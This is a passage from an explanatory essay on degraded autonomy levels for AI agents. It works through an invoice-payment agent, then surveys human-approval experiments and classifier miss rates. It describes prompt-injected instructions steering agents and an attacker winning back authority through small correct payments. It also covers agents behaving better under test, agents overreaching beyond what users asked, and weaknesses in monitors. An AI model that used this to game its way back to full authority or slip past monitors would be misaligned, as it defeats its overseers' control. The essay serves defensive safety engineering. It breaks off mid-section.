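- **Sources:** the agent has read no free text from outside the company during this task.
- **Ledger:** the payments in the ledger match the bank's records.
- **Approver:** an employee who may approve actions is available.

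In ConSert terms, the supplier condition is a demand and the others are runtime evidence. The company could map them to levels like this:

| What fails | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full service | All the conditions hold |
| Scanner | Spending cap | A new version might read $500.00 as $50,000 |
| Supplier | No delegation | Nobody knows what the other agent will do with the data |
| Sources | Confirmation of every tool call | Hidden instructions may be steering the agent |
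| Ledger | Read-only | The agent can't tell which invoices the company has already paid |
| The checks themselves | Stop | Nobody can establish any of the conditions |

The approver condition matters only when the agent needs confirmation. The cap must also limit the daily total, because an agent limited to $500 per payment could otherwise make a hundred payments in a day.

These levels don't involve checking individual payments. If a supplier's account number changed yesterday, a $300 payment to the new account is within the spending cap, although it may well be fraud. A plan check like NEXUS could send that payment to a person if it had a rule about new accounts. But it would probably allow a $4,000 payment to a familiar account even if an untested scanner had misread the amount, so the company would need both the levels and the plan check.

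### Confirmation compared with read-only

The table appears to rank the levels from most to least permissive. One can test this by listing requests and marking which levels permit each one. "Stop" permits no requests, so it is left out here.

| Request | Full service | Spending cap | No delegation | Confirmation | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search email, unapproved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
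| Pay $300, unapproved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay $4,000, unapproved | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pay $4,000, approved | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask the supplier's agent, unapproved | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ask the supplier's agent, approved | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

(The spending cap covers approved payments too, because an approver who looks only at the scanner's output will see the same wrong amount.)

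Let Q(L) be the set of requests that level L permits. Level L₁ is at least as strict as level L₂ only if

Q(L₁) ⊆ Q(L₂)

Confirmation and read-only fail this test in both directions. The agent can make a $4,000 payment that a person has approved under confirmation but not under read-only, and it can search old email all night unsupervised under read-only but not under confirmation. Four of the ten pairs in the table have no ranking, so the levels form only a partial order, as do ACCA's authority states.

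When degraded levels are ranked in a numbered list, losing a safety condition can give an agent a new permission. For example, the company might rank confirmation above read-only. The agent opens a suspicious email and drops to confirmation. When the last approver goes home, the software moves the agent down to read-only. The agent can now search the company's email without approval, even though the suspicious text is still influencing it. The absence of NOT gates in a ConSert wouldn't prevent this, because the read-only guarantee was true all along and was only ranked below confirmation.

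*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rule that would catch the error. In its model, an agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only with specified evidence, and a move between two levels that can't be ranked against each other counts as growth. The six o'clock move would therefore need evidence that unapproved searching was safe.

The company could also drop the list and let restrictions accumulate, so that the agent keeps only the requests permitted by the restrictions from every failed condition. If the sources and ledger conditions both fail, it can read, but only with approval. If the sources condition fails and no approver is available, it can do nothing until morning. A lost condition can then never add a permission. This makes more work for the safety engineers, because four conditions that each impose a restriction can fail in 16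 combinations, and the engineers have to check that each combination is safe and leaves the agent with something useful to do.

### Payments and tasks already under way

A tractor that drops to a lower operating level may leave a half-made bale, which the farmer can see. An agent's unfinished work may be harder to find because it can be spread across several companies' computers.

Suppose the invoice agent handles each payment by sending the money, marking the invoice as paid and then emailing the supplier. If the ledger check fails just after the money is sent, the read-only level prevents the agent from marking the invoice as paid. The invoice still looks unpaid, so someone may pay it again. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends two standard remedies. An idempotency token is a unique label that makes a repeated request take effect only once, which would stop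 the second payment if both requests carried the same label. A compensating action offsets a step that has already taken effect, for example by requesting a refund.

A compensating action changes something, however, so a strict read-only level would block it. The level needs a narrow exception for finishing or reversing work that has already begun. Robotics has the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot arm carrying a heavy load may have to put it down before stopping, and that a system shouldn't abandon a protective task in a state that makes the original danger worse.

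Attackers could exploit the exception by getting the agent to present a new payment as the completion of an old one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each human approval to one exact tool call, with all its details, and lets the approval expire. The company could similarly restrict the exception to steps that the enforcement point recorded before the level dropped.

Shajari designed the epoch for queued actions. Suppose the agent schedules a $4,000 payment on Monday for Friday, and the scanner's provider releases a new version on Wednesday. The spending cap now applies and the epoch has changed, so the payment tool rejects the payment on Friday. But if the agent has already sent the instruction to the bank, the bank will pay on Friday because it doesn't check the epoch. Checking the epoch just before sending the instruction makes this less likely, but the agent's authority could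 still change before the bank accepts. To rule that out, the bank would have to compare the epochs as part of accepting the payment. Once the bank has accepted, the company can only try to cancel the payment or get the money back.

The prototype uses one epoch counter for all of an agent's authority, so a problem with the supplier's guarantee, which affects only delegation, would also cancel every queued payment. Shajari warns of "authority-denial" attacks, in which someone deliberately produces alarming evidence to trigger repeated drops in authority. Anyone able to email the invoice agent could try this to delay payments to a competitor. Using a separate counter for each task or requiring a second source for ambiguous evidence would limit the damage, but Shajari has tested neither.

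Delegated work is even harder to recall. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, observe that stopping an agent's program may not end its task's authority, because the agent may have left behind subtasks on other machines, scheduled jobs or access credentials that still work. They consider a permission fully withdrawn only when every piece of work that relied on it has ended, has a record showing that it took effect before the cutoff, or has its own separate permission. Every service that could act on the old permission must also have started refusing it.

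The "no delegation" level does much less than this. It blocks new requests to the supplier's agent but doesn't withdraw a question that the agent received an hour ago and may have passed on. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested design, requires that delegated authority never exceed that of the agent delegating it. This is easy to check at the moment of delegation, but if the first agent later loses authority, someone needs a record of every handover to reduce the other agents' authority too.

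*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for overseeing the whole chain to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. For the invoice agent, that would presumably be the company. The company can cut off the supplier's access to its ledger, but it can't erase what the supplier's agent has already read. It would be safer to share little in the first place and issue credentials that expire within minutes.

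### Evidence for returning to full service

Zhang and Zhang require evidence only for increases in authority. A good reason for this is that returning to full service by mistake can cost the company money, whereas dropping a level by mistake usually loses it some time.

Zhang and Zhang also consider where the evidence for restoring an agent's authority comes from. If the invoice agent can remove its spending cap by making 50 small payments correctly, an attacker who controls it could make those payments and then steal a large sum. The cap would still reduce losses from ordinary mistakes, but the worst case would be as bad as with no cap. They conclude that a lower level limits what an attacker can do only if returning to a higher level requires something the agent can't produce with its current authority, such as a fresh approval from a person or a result from an independent evaluator.

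The Singapore Consensus, however, recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. The two positions are compatible if performance serves as evidence of competence and a separate safeguard protects against manipulation. Even then, an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, a weakness Shajari acknowledges in ACCA.

The evidence should also match the reason for the drop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires that a robot resume only after the original problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority, and limits how often the robot may try to recover automatically. For the invoice agent, some of this evidence is easy to get. The company can test the new scanner, reconcile the ledger with the bank or get a new guarantee from the supplier.

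The sources condition is different because an agent can't undo having read a suspicious email, whereas a tractor regains its GPS signal when it leaves the trees. The email stays in the model's context, and the agent may have saved notes about it, so the company has to start a new session without either. If the company instead declares the email harmless after a quick look, it is relying on a person to spot deliberately hidden instructions.

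Conditions that come and go, like the tractor's GPS signal, also cause problems. If the ledger and the bank's records disagree for a few minutes every hour, each drop to read-only could leave payments half finished. Shajari suggests making promotion slower than demotion and adding waiting periods, though the trading tests didn't include this.

After some changes, the agent shouldn't return to its old level. Zhang and Zhang have the user list in advance which changes leave a permission in force. If the company replaces the agent's model and the list doesn't include that change, the permission is suspended, even for a $5 payment, and the user has to decide again whether to grant it.

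### Whether any level can always be granted

In a ConSert, the default level has no outside conditions. Confirmation can't be the invoice agent's default level, because confirmation needs an approver. Read-only also has a condition, since its tools must do nothing except read. The invoice agent's scanner is an outside service, so every document it reads goes to another company. An agent that can open web pages can leak private data by including it in the address it requests.

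A read-only agent can also do harm through what it tells people. If it reports that a forged invoice is genuine, an employee may pay it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents with deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure and finds every kind at both autonomy levels it compares. The level affected what form a failure took, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. These effects are good reasons to lower an agent's autonomy, but they don't make the lower level safe under all conditions.

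Stopping is the only degraded level that needs nothing from outside, because the enforcement point can always refuse the next tool call. In the formal sense, then, every agent has a default level. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the agent was doing. Stopping an invoice agent may cause a late fee, while stopping an agent that watches a network for intruders leaves the network unguarded. Nowaczyk's design for a vehicle diagnosis agent combines stopping with an explanation and an immediate handover to a person, which requires someone to be available to take over.

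The company can make stopping safer by restricting what the agent starts. The Simplex architecture leaves its advanced controller in charge only while the simple one could still recover. Similarly, the company could let the agent begin a step only if it could stop at any later point and leave things in an acceptable state. The payment tool could hold each payment until its ledger entry exists, so that an interruption leaves a visible unpaid item rather than a payment with no record. The agent could start on each invoice a week before it is due, and separate software could alert an employee whenever the agent stops. With those arrangements, stopping is a reasonable default for paying invoices.

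Some jobs have no such stopping points. An agent redirecting traffic during a network failure may make things worse by stopping halfway. Its default would have to be more specific, such as restoring the last configuration that worked, and that level has its own conditions, including a stored copy that is still correct.

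## What a safety argument for a degraded mode must show

A company that gives its agent a read-only level still has to show that the agent is safe enough there, and that it will get there when it should. For any degraded level, the safety argument needs to support five claims:

1. The system detects that a condition for the current level has failed.
2. It switches before the failure can cause serious harm.
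3. Software outside the model enforces the new restrictions.
4. The remaining harm is acceptable for as long as the agent stays at the lower level.
5. The switch itself does no harm.

Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that activates a fallback controller when an automated car is heading for a state from which it can't complete its mission. The fallback activated in all 30 failures the paper analyzes but didn't prevent them. Missing or late detection contributed to only nine. Dense traffic and awkward checkpoint positions left the fallback controller too little room to recover, so a better monitor alone would not have fixed most of these cases.

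### Detecting, switching and enforcing

A check needs a third possible result, "unknown", for when its data are missing or too uncertain. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report this instead of passing on a doubtful result. The certificate has to treat "unknown" as a failed condition, or the agent would stay at full service when a monitor breaks.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting a check's alarm threshold by weighing missed problems against false alarms, detection delays and the workload of human reviewers. A low threshold catches more problems, but it also sends more harmless work to the reviewers, who still have to catch the problems the check misses.

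The faster an agent can do damage, the faster it must switch to the degraded mode. Suppose an agent can send a payment every two seconds and a monitor checks its conditions once a minute. If a condition fails just after a check, the agent can send about 30 payments before the next one. The company running the agent could instead check the conditions before every payment. That slows the agent down a little, so the company might save these checks for actions that are hard to undo.

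Telling the model not to send email isn't enforcement, because the hidden instructions that made the restriction necessary may also cause the model to ignore it. Removing the email tool is better, but an agent that can run code may find another way to send a message. The enforcement point therefore has to control the effects of the agent's actions, not just which tools it can call. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) presents ARGUS, a system that does this. The computer's operator writes rules about effects, for example that a file may leave the machine only after a successful content scan and with valid authorization. If the scanning tool breaks and the agent plans a different route, the rule still applies because it is separate from the agent's plan. This matters for degraded levels because losing a tool is the kind of event that makes an agent look for another route.

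### Comparing harm at two levels

A lower level has to be at least as safe as the one above it in the situations that trigger the switch. Let e be a pattern of evidence that moves the agent from an upper level a to a lower level b. Then the requirement is:

E[H_b + S | e] ≤ E[H_a | e]

Here H_a and H_b are the harm at each level over the same period, S is the harm from switching, and E[… | e] is the expected value given the evidence e.

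Engineers might overlook the "given e" and test the lower level only under ordinary conditions, where it may look very safe, even though the agent will use it when something has gone wrong. For example, braking in the lane is harmless on an empty road, but the remote driver's radio link may fail in heavy traffic, where the same braking could be dangerous. The requirement must also hold for each triggering pattern separately, since a good average can hide one pattern in which the lower level makes things worse.

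Showing that a lower level is safer than the one above it isn't enough if the level above has become very dangerous. The argument must also set an absolute limit on the expected harm at the lower level, and that harm usually grows with time. An invoice agent that is read-only for an afternoon does its company almost no harm, but after a month unpaid suppliers may stop delivering. A level like this needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when it expires.

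The numbers in this example are invented. The invoice agent performs 100,000 tasks a year, and 1,000 of them contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A monitor flags 900 of these attacks, along with 9,100 harmless tasks, and the agent drops to confirmation for each flagged task. The other 100 attacks come in through the document scanner, which the monitor doesn't cover.

At full service, an attack costs the company $1,000 on average. At the confirmation level, approvers prevent 70% of that loss, so $300 remains. Each drop costs $4 in staff time and delay, plus an average of $2 for payments left half finished.

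| | Always full service | With confirmation level |
|---|---|---|
| 900 flagged attacks | $900,000 | $270,000 |
| 100 undetected attacks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 drops to confirmation | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $430,000 |

For the flagged tasks alone, the expected harm falls from $90 to $33 per task, so the lower level meets the requirement. But the undetected attacks make up almost a quarter of the remaining loss. Even perfect approvers wouldn't reduce that share, because the agent never enters the level where they would see the payments.

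The result also depends on how often an alarm is real. If q is the share of flagged tasks that are attacks, confirmation is no worse than full service when

300q + 6 ≤ 1,000q

which means q has to be at least 0.86%, or about one flagged task in 117. In the example it is 9%. If the monitor became much more sensitive to harmless text, or attacks became rare, the same confirmation level would do more harm than good. It would also fail if the approvers approved everything, however accurate the monitor was. The 70% is therefore a crucial number, and the company can't derive it from the design of the system.

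### What engineers can check completely

Suppose a certificate has eight yes-or-no conditions. They can hold or fail in 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and a short program can check that each pattern leads to exactly one level. The program can also compare each pattern with those that differ only by one additional failed condition. These 1,024 comparisons would expose any case in which losing a condition gives the agent a new permission.

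Engineers can check the enforcement point in a similar way if its list of permitted actions is short and fixed. They can show, for instance, that no entry on the read-only list leads to the payment tool.

Engineers can't check everything the model might do with the permissions it keeps. An agent that takes 20 steps with ten tools has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, before counting what it writes into each request. Zheng and colleagues advise concentrating formal proofs on the parts of a system whose correctness someone can specify and check independently. For the rest, engineers have to rely on samples of behavior.

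If 3,000 independent test runs produce no harm, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000 runs. But this holds only for situations like the tested ones, and an attacker will look for a different one. Bensalem and colleagues point out that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to an agent's individual steps, because each step in a run depends on the steps before it. They add that a company must estimate the probabilities again from new runs when it replaces the model. A company that changes models every few months would have to repeat the tests for every level it uses.

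Hard limits reduce the need to predict the agent's behavior. If the enforcement point caps spending at $500 a day and the agent can stay at the degraded level for three days at most, it can't spend more than $1,500, whatever the model does. The cap doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as leaked data, which still need an estimate.

### One model at every level

In the Simplex architecture, a separate, verified controller takes over from the unverified one. An agent that drops a level usually keeps the same model, with the same text in its context, and only its permissions change.

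*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, gives an example from a hospital. A monitor detects that an agent is trying to open the records of patients who aren't assigned to the clinician it works for. The agent drops to a restricted mode where it can't make new queries or change data but can still summarize charts it has permission to see. The restriction protects the other patients' privacy, but nobody yet knows why the agent tried to open those records. If it was following hidden instructions or had confused two patients, its summaries may be wrong, and a clinician may act on them.

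Harm is more likely to get through when the same cause produces the agent's mistake and defeats the lower level. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake at full service in 1% of tasks, and its lower level fails to contain a mistake in 1% of cases. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through in 1 task in 10,000. But if whatever causes the mistake always defeats the lower level too, harm gets through in 1 task in 100. For example, a model that attackers have tricked into paying a forged invoice may also write a convincing summary of it for the approver.

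Robots have the same weakness. *Physical AI* warns that a single fault in sensing, timing or the model can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback. A robot carrying a mug might respond to a fault by setting the mug down, but this requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it. If the fault is in the camera, the robot may not be able to find either. The survey therefore recommends testing the safeguards together as well as individually.

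Using a different model at the lower level helps somewhat, but Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models have learned from much of the same data, so their failures would still be correlated. Leaving the model out where possible would be more effective. An approver could look at the original invoice and the supplier's stored account number instead of the agent's summary, and a simple program could pay invoices that a person had already approved.

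The people who take over must also be able to work independently of the agents' infrastructure. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, a guide for companies that run agents, warns against keeping emergency instructions in a system that depends on that infrastructure, because staff would lose access to the instructions when the agents fail.

### Fallbacks that rarely run

Engineers who run large online services have a more basic objection to degraded modes. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks because they run only when something has already gone wrong, and those conditions are hard to reproduce in a test. A bug in a fallback can stay hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers who wrote the code have probably forgotten how it works.

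Gabrielson describes an outage from around 2001, after Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. The web servers normally got this information from a cache, a local store of recent answers, and if the cache failed, they queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database at once, which locked it up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's fulfillment centers stopped worldwide because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

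Human approvers could have the same problem as that database. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each sends 12 requests an hour when it is at the confirmation level. Usually only one or two agents are at that level, so the staff can read every request carefully. If a shared email filter breaks, none of the agents can show that their sources are clean, all 50 move to the confirmation level, and the staff receive 600 requests an hour. A test with a single agent would not reveal this problem.

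The objection applies to some degraded levels more than others. Gabrielson is writing about fallbacks that try to produce the same result in another way, whereas read-only mainly removes permissions, which is simpler. Amazon often prefers to return an error and let the calling system handle it, and an agent that stops and informs its user does something similar. The objection applies more strongly to confirmation because it adds people, a queue and a new way for each action to proceed.

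Gabrielson also asks why a system doesn't use its fallback all the time if the fallback is good enough for an emergency. For most agent tasks, the agent can do less at the lower level. But if a user only wants a summary, the agent needs only read access, so the company could start such tasks at read-only and have no switch to test.

When a fallback is essential, Amazon uses it as often as possible in production. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, suggests keeping a few servers close to overload so that the code for degraded service gets regular use. It also recommends an alert when too many servers enter that mode, which would have been useful for the 50 agents.

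A company could do the same by sending 2% of its agents' ordinary tasks through the confirmation level. This would test whether requests reach the approvers and whether approved actions run correctly. Ordinary tasks seldom contain attacks, so to measure how well approvers detect them, the company would have to include harmless imitation attacks in the drills and count how many the approvers caught. It should also test several failures at once. The AWS guide lists testing recovery procedures only separately as a common problem, because teams then don't discover failures that spread between components until a real incident.

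Google's chapter recommends a quick way to turn off complex degradation in case it activates by mistake. This advice is poorly suited to agents. Turning off degradation on an overloaded website risks slower pages, but for an agent it would restore full permissions while a safety condition might still be false. Using such a switch would therefore require the same evidence as any other return to full service.

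### Three layers of guarantees

In May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues proposed a more formal way to construct the safety argument. They divide the argument into three layers because different facts about an agent's task become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest.

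- **User layer:** Before the robot observes anything, this layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request, the rules and ethical limits. It would reject a plan that left out the water or entered a room during rest hours.
- **Operational layer:** Using sensor data, this layer decides whether the robot has approval to act in the current situation and how freely. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
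- **Functional layer:** This layer supervises the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Problems also travel back up. When the robot finds that someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the upper layers revise the plan.

Degraded levels belong in the operational layer, which sets the robot's "autonomy envelope": its level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint. If conditions worsen, the layer must tighten this envelope or move the robot to a minimal risk condition.

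Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, and its guarantee provides the assumption for the next layer. The guarantees hold only with some probability. If U, O and F stand for the events that the three layers' guarantees hold, the probability that the whole system is safe is:

Pr(safe) = Pr(U) × Pr(O | U) × Pr(F | U and O)

The last two factors are hard to estimate. If engineers know only how often each layer's guarantee holds by itself, they can still calculate a minimum:

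Pr(safe) ≥ Pr(U) + Pr(O) + Pr(F) − 2

For example, three layers that each hold 95% of the time give a system that is safe at least 85% of the time.

The paper also gives a tighter minimum, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. That formula is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose a fault in a shared model makes all three fail together 5% of the time, and they never fail otherwise. The system is safe 95% of the time, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 = 1, which means perfect safety. A certifier who used it would overestimate safety when all three layers can fail together, which a shared model makes more likely.

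Bensalem and colleagues conclude that if one model serves several layers, assuming independent failures makes the estimate too pessimistic. This is correct for layers that must all work, because fewer runs fail in total when failures coincide. For a fallback, the same assumption makes the estimate too optimistic, because a fallback is meant to help when something else has failed, and coinciding failures make it less likely to work then.

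The proposal leaves open how to weaken a guarantee gradually. Bensalem and colleagues would like a small violation of an assumption to weaken the guarantee by a proportionally small amount, much as in the cruise-control contract. That requires a way to measure violations. Delays can be measured in milliseconds and distances in meters, but nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of an agent's plans. "Pay invoice 1043" and "pay invoice 1034" look almost the same but may send money to different companies, and two plans with no words in common can have the same effect.

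Until someone finds such a measure, fixed levels with yes-or-no conditions are easier to defend. They are cruder, but engineers can say exactly when each one applies.

### Aviation standards and the EU AI Act

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way, including some that use machine learning. It describes an arrangement like Simplex, with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A person can serve as a recovery function. One of the standard's examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

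*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind this edition, which was still a draft when they wrote. Every situation in which the complex function may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation in that situation. The monitor, switch and recovery function may perform less well than the function they supervise, but engineers must develop them to the level of assurance that function's job requires.

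Applied to agents, this would mean a company couldn't let an agent start a task at full service unless it had already shown that a safe lower level would be available throughout the task. The draft also bars safety components from directly using data that nobody has assured, so a monitor couldn't simply accept an agent's own statement that its sources were clean.

Another benefit ASTM lists is that companies can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This benefit extends to an agent only if its lower levels don't depend on the model, because otherwise a new model also changes the recovery function.

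The standard gives less guidance on choosing between several degraded levels. The committee discussed moving between recovery functions and accounting for their availability, but Nagarajan and colleagues report that it left both out of the requirements because it considered them too specific to each design.

The European Union's AI Act is much less detailed. Its rules on fallbacks apply to high-risk AI systems, which include certain regulated products and listed uses such as screening job applicants. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count. The current rules on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to enable the people overseeing a system, as appropriate and proportionate, to stop it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also help these people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on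 the system's output, which is a danger for any confirmation level.

For robustness, the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the article doesn't require a fallback. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes fail-safe plans as ways to interrupt operation safely when certain anomalies occur or the system leaves set boundaries. None of these passages mentions a series of degraded levels, but they leave providers free to use one.

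A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes a little further and recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is at risk. If they don't respond within a period established as safe, the system should be able to shut down automatically. The guide's example of redundancy is a system that assesses complaints made to the police and runs in several data centers. This keeps the service available when one site fails, but identical copies of a model would assess a misleading complaint the same way.

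None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament postponed them in May 2026, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Providers that follow the EU's official standards will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, and it covers quality management. The others, including any that might explain how to show that a halted system is in a safe state, were still in development.

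## Experiments on human confirmation as a fallback

The calculation for the invoice agent's confirmation level used an invented figure of 70% for the share of loss from flagged attacks that approvers prevented. Three experiments from the second half of 2026 measured how often people stop an agent's harmful or unwanted actions. With ordinary approval prompts, the rates ranged from 14% to 60%.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

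Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command. It can also run in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews commands and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

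The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
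| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. A person working behind the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

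Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was changing the default. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session may also have more than one cause. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

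### Eighteen actions on a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated assistant for a day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

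The participants worked under one of three systems:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** they allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review (44 people):** a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people):** before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

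Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of the overreach, automated review 53.9% and standing rules 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between standing rules and automated review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did badly mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of those, about two thirds. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the user needed, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

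Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the per-action group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which carries little risk, and someone may be glad of $12 travel insurance they forgot to request. But people also approved actions they had said they didn't want. Participants in the rules group had answered "never" to similar examples before the day began, yet they approved 24 of the 56 matching actions that later came up as prompts.

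### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Automated review did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment and slightly worse than per-action approval in Yan's. The results differ mostly because Anthropic's classifier blocked commands by itself, while Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. Yan's model referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time.

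If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The 53.9% therefore measures people's decisions on actions a model had already flagged as doubtful, which is close to how a confirmation level works.

The two groups still performed very differently when they reviewed every action, stopping 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in the other. Their tasks may explain much of this difference. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, like someone supervising a new assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do, which the prompts interrupted.

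In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't.

The overreach was also easier to recognize in Yan's study. A reader can tell what will happen from "Read your private messages," but recognizing even a clearly dangerous command requires knowing what it does. Overreach was also common in Yan's study, where seven of the 18 actions overreached. Each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among what could be more than 50 ordinary ones, and people who have seen only harmless requests for an hour have little reason to expect a bad one.

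Session length alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the commands even early in their sessions. The group with no software background did better than the group that tested software for a living. This doesn't show that expertise is harmful, because the studies differed in several ways at once and neither tested those differences separately.

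### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which covers an earlier version, describes the classifier less favorably. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, then the model reasons carefully about the flagged actions and allows most of them.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
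| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" action is one where the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. The set contains only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also can't be used to tell whether people would do better or worse, because it consists of actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards.

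In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the user knows what they meant. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some decisions depend on facts about the user that are not in the request, so no model can work them out. They found runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production systems they reviewed.

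Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no such knowledge. A developer protecting their own files might do better than 13.6%. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it kept that advice when it made auto mode the default.

The safety company Apollo Research has since tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

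Some commands are dangerous only because of the files they act on. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program, but deletes the source code in a folder where someone has altered the build instructions. They tested six existing systems on 102 tasks with hidden harm of this kind, and at least 35% of the tasks ended in harm under each system. One of the six was auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier.

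Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. That reduced the harmful outcomes to 7.8%. A person could use the same evidence to tell the two folders apart, which is impossible from the command alone.

### Out of 1,000 dangerous commands

The results of Anthropic's experiment make it possible to compare several arrangements. For 1,000 commands like the ones in the test, the numbers that would get through are:

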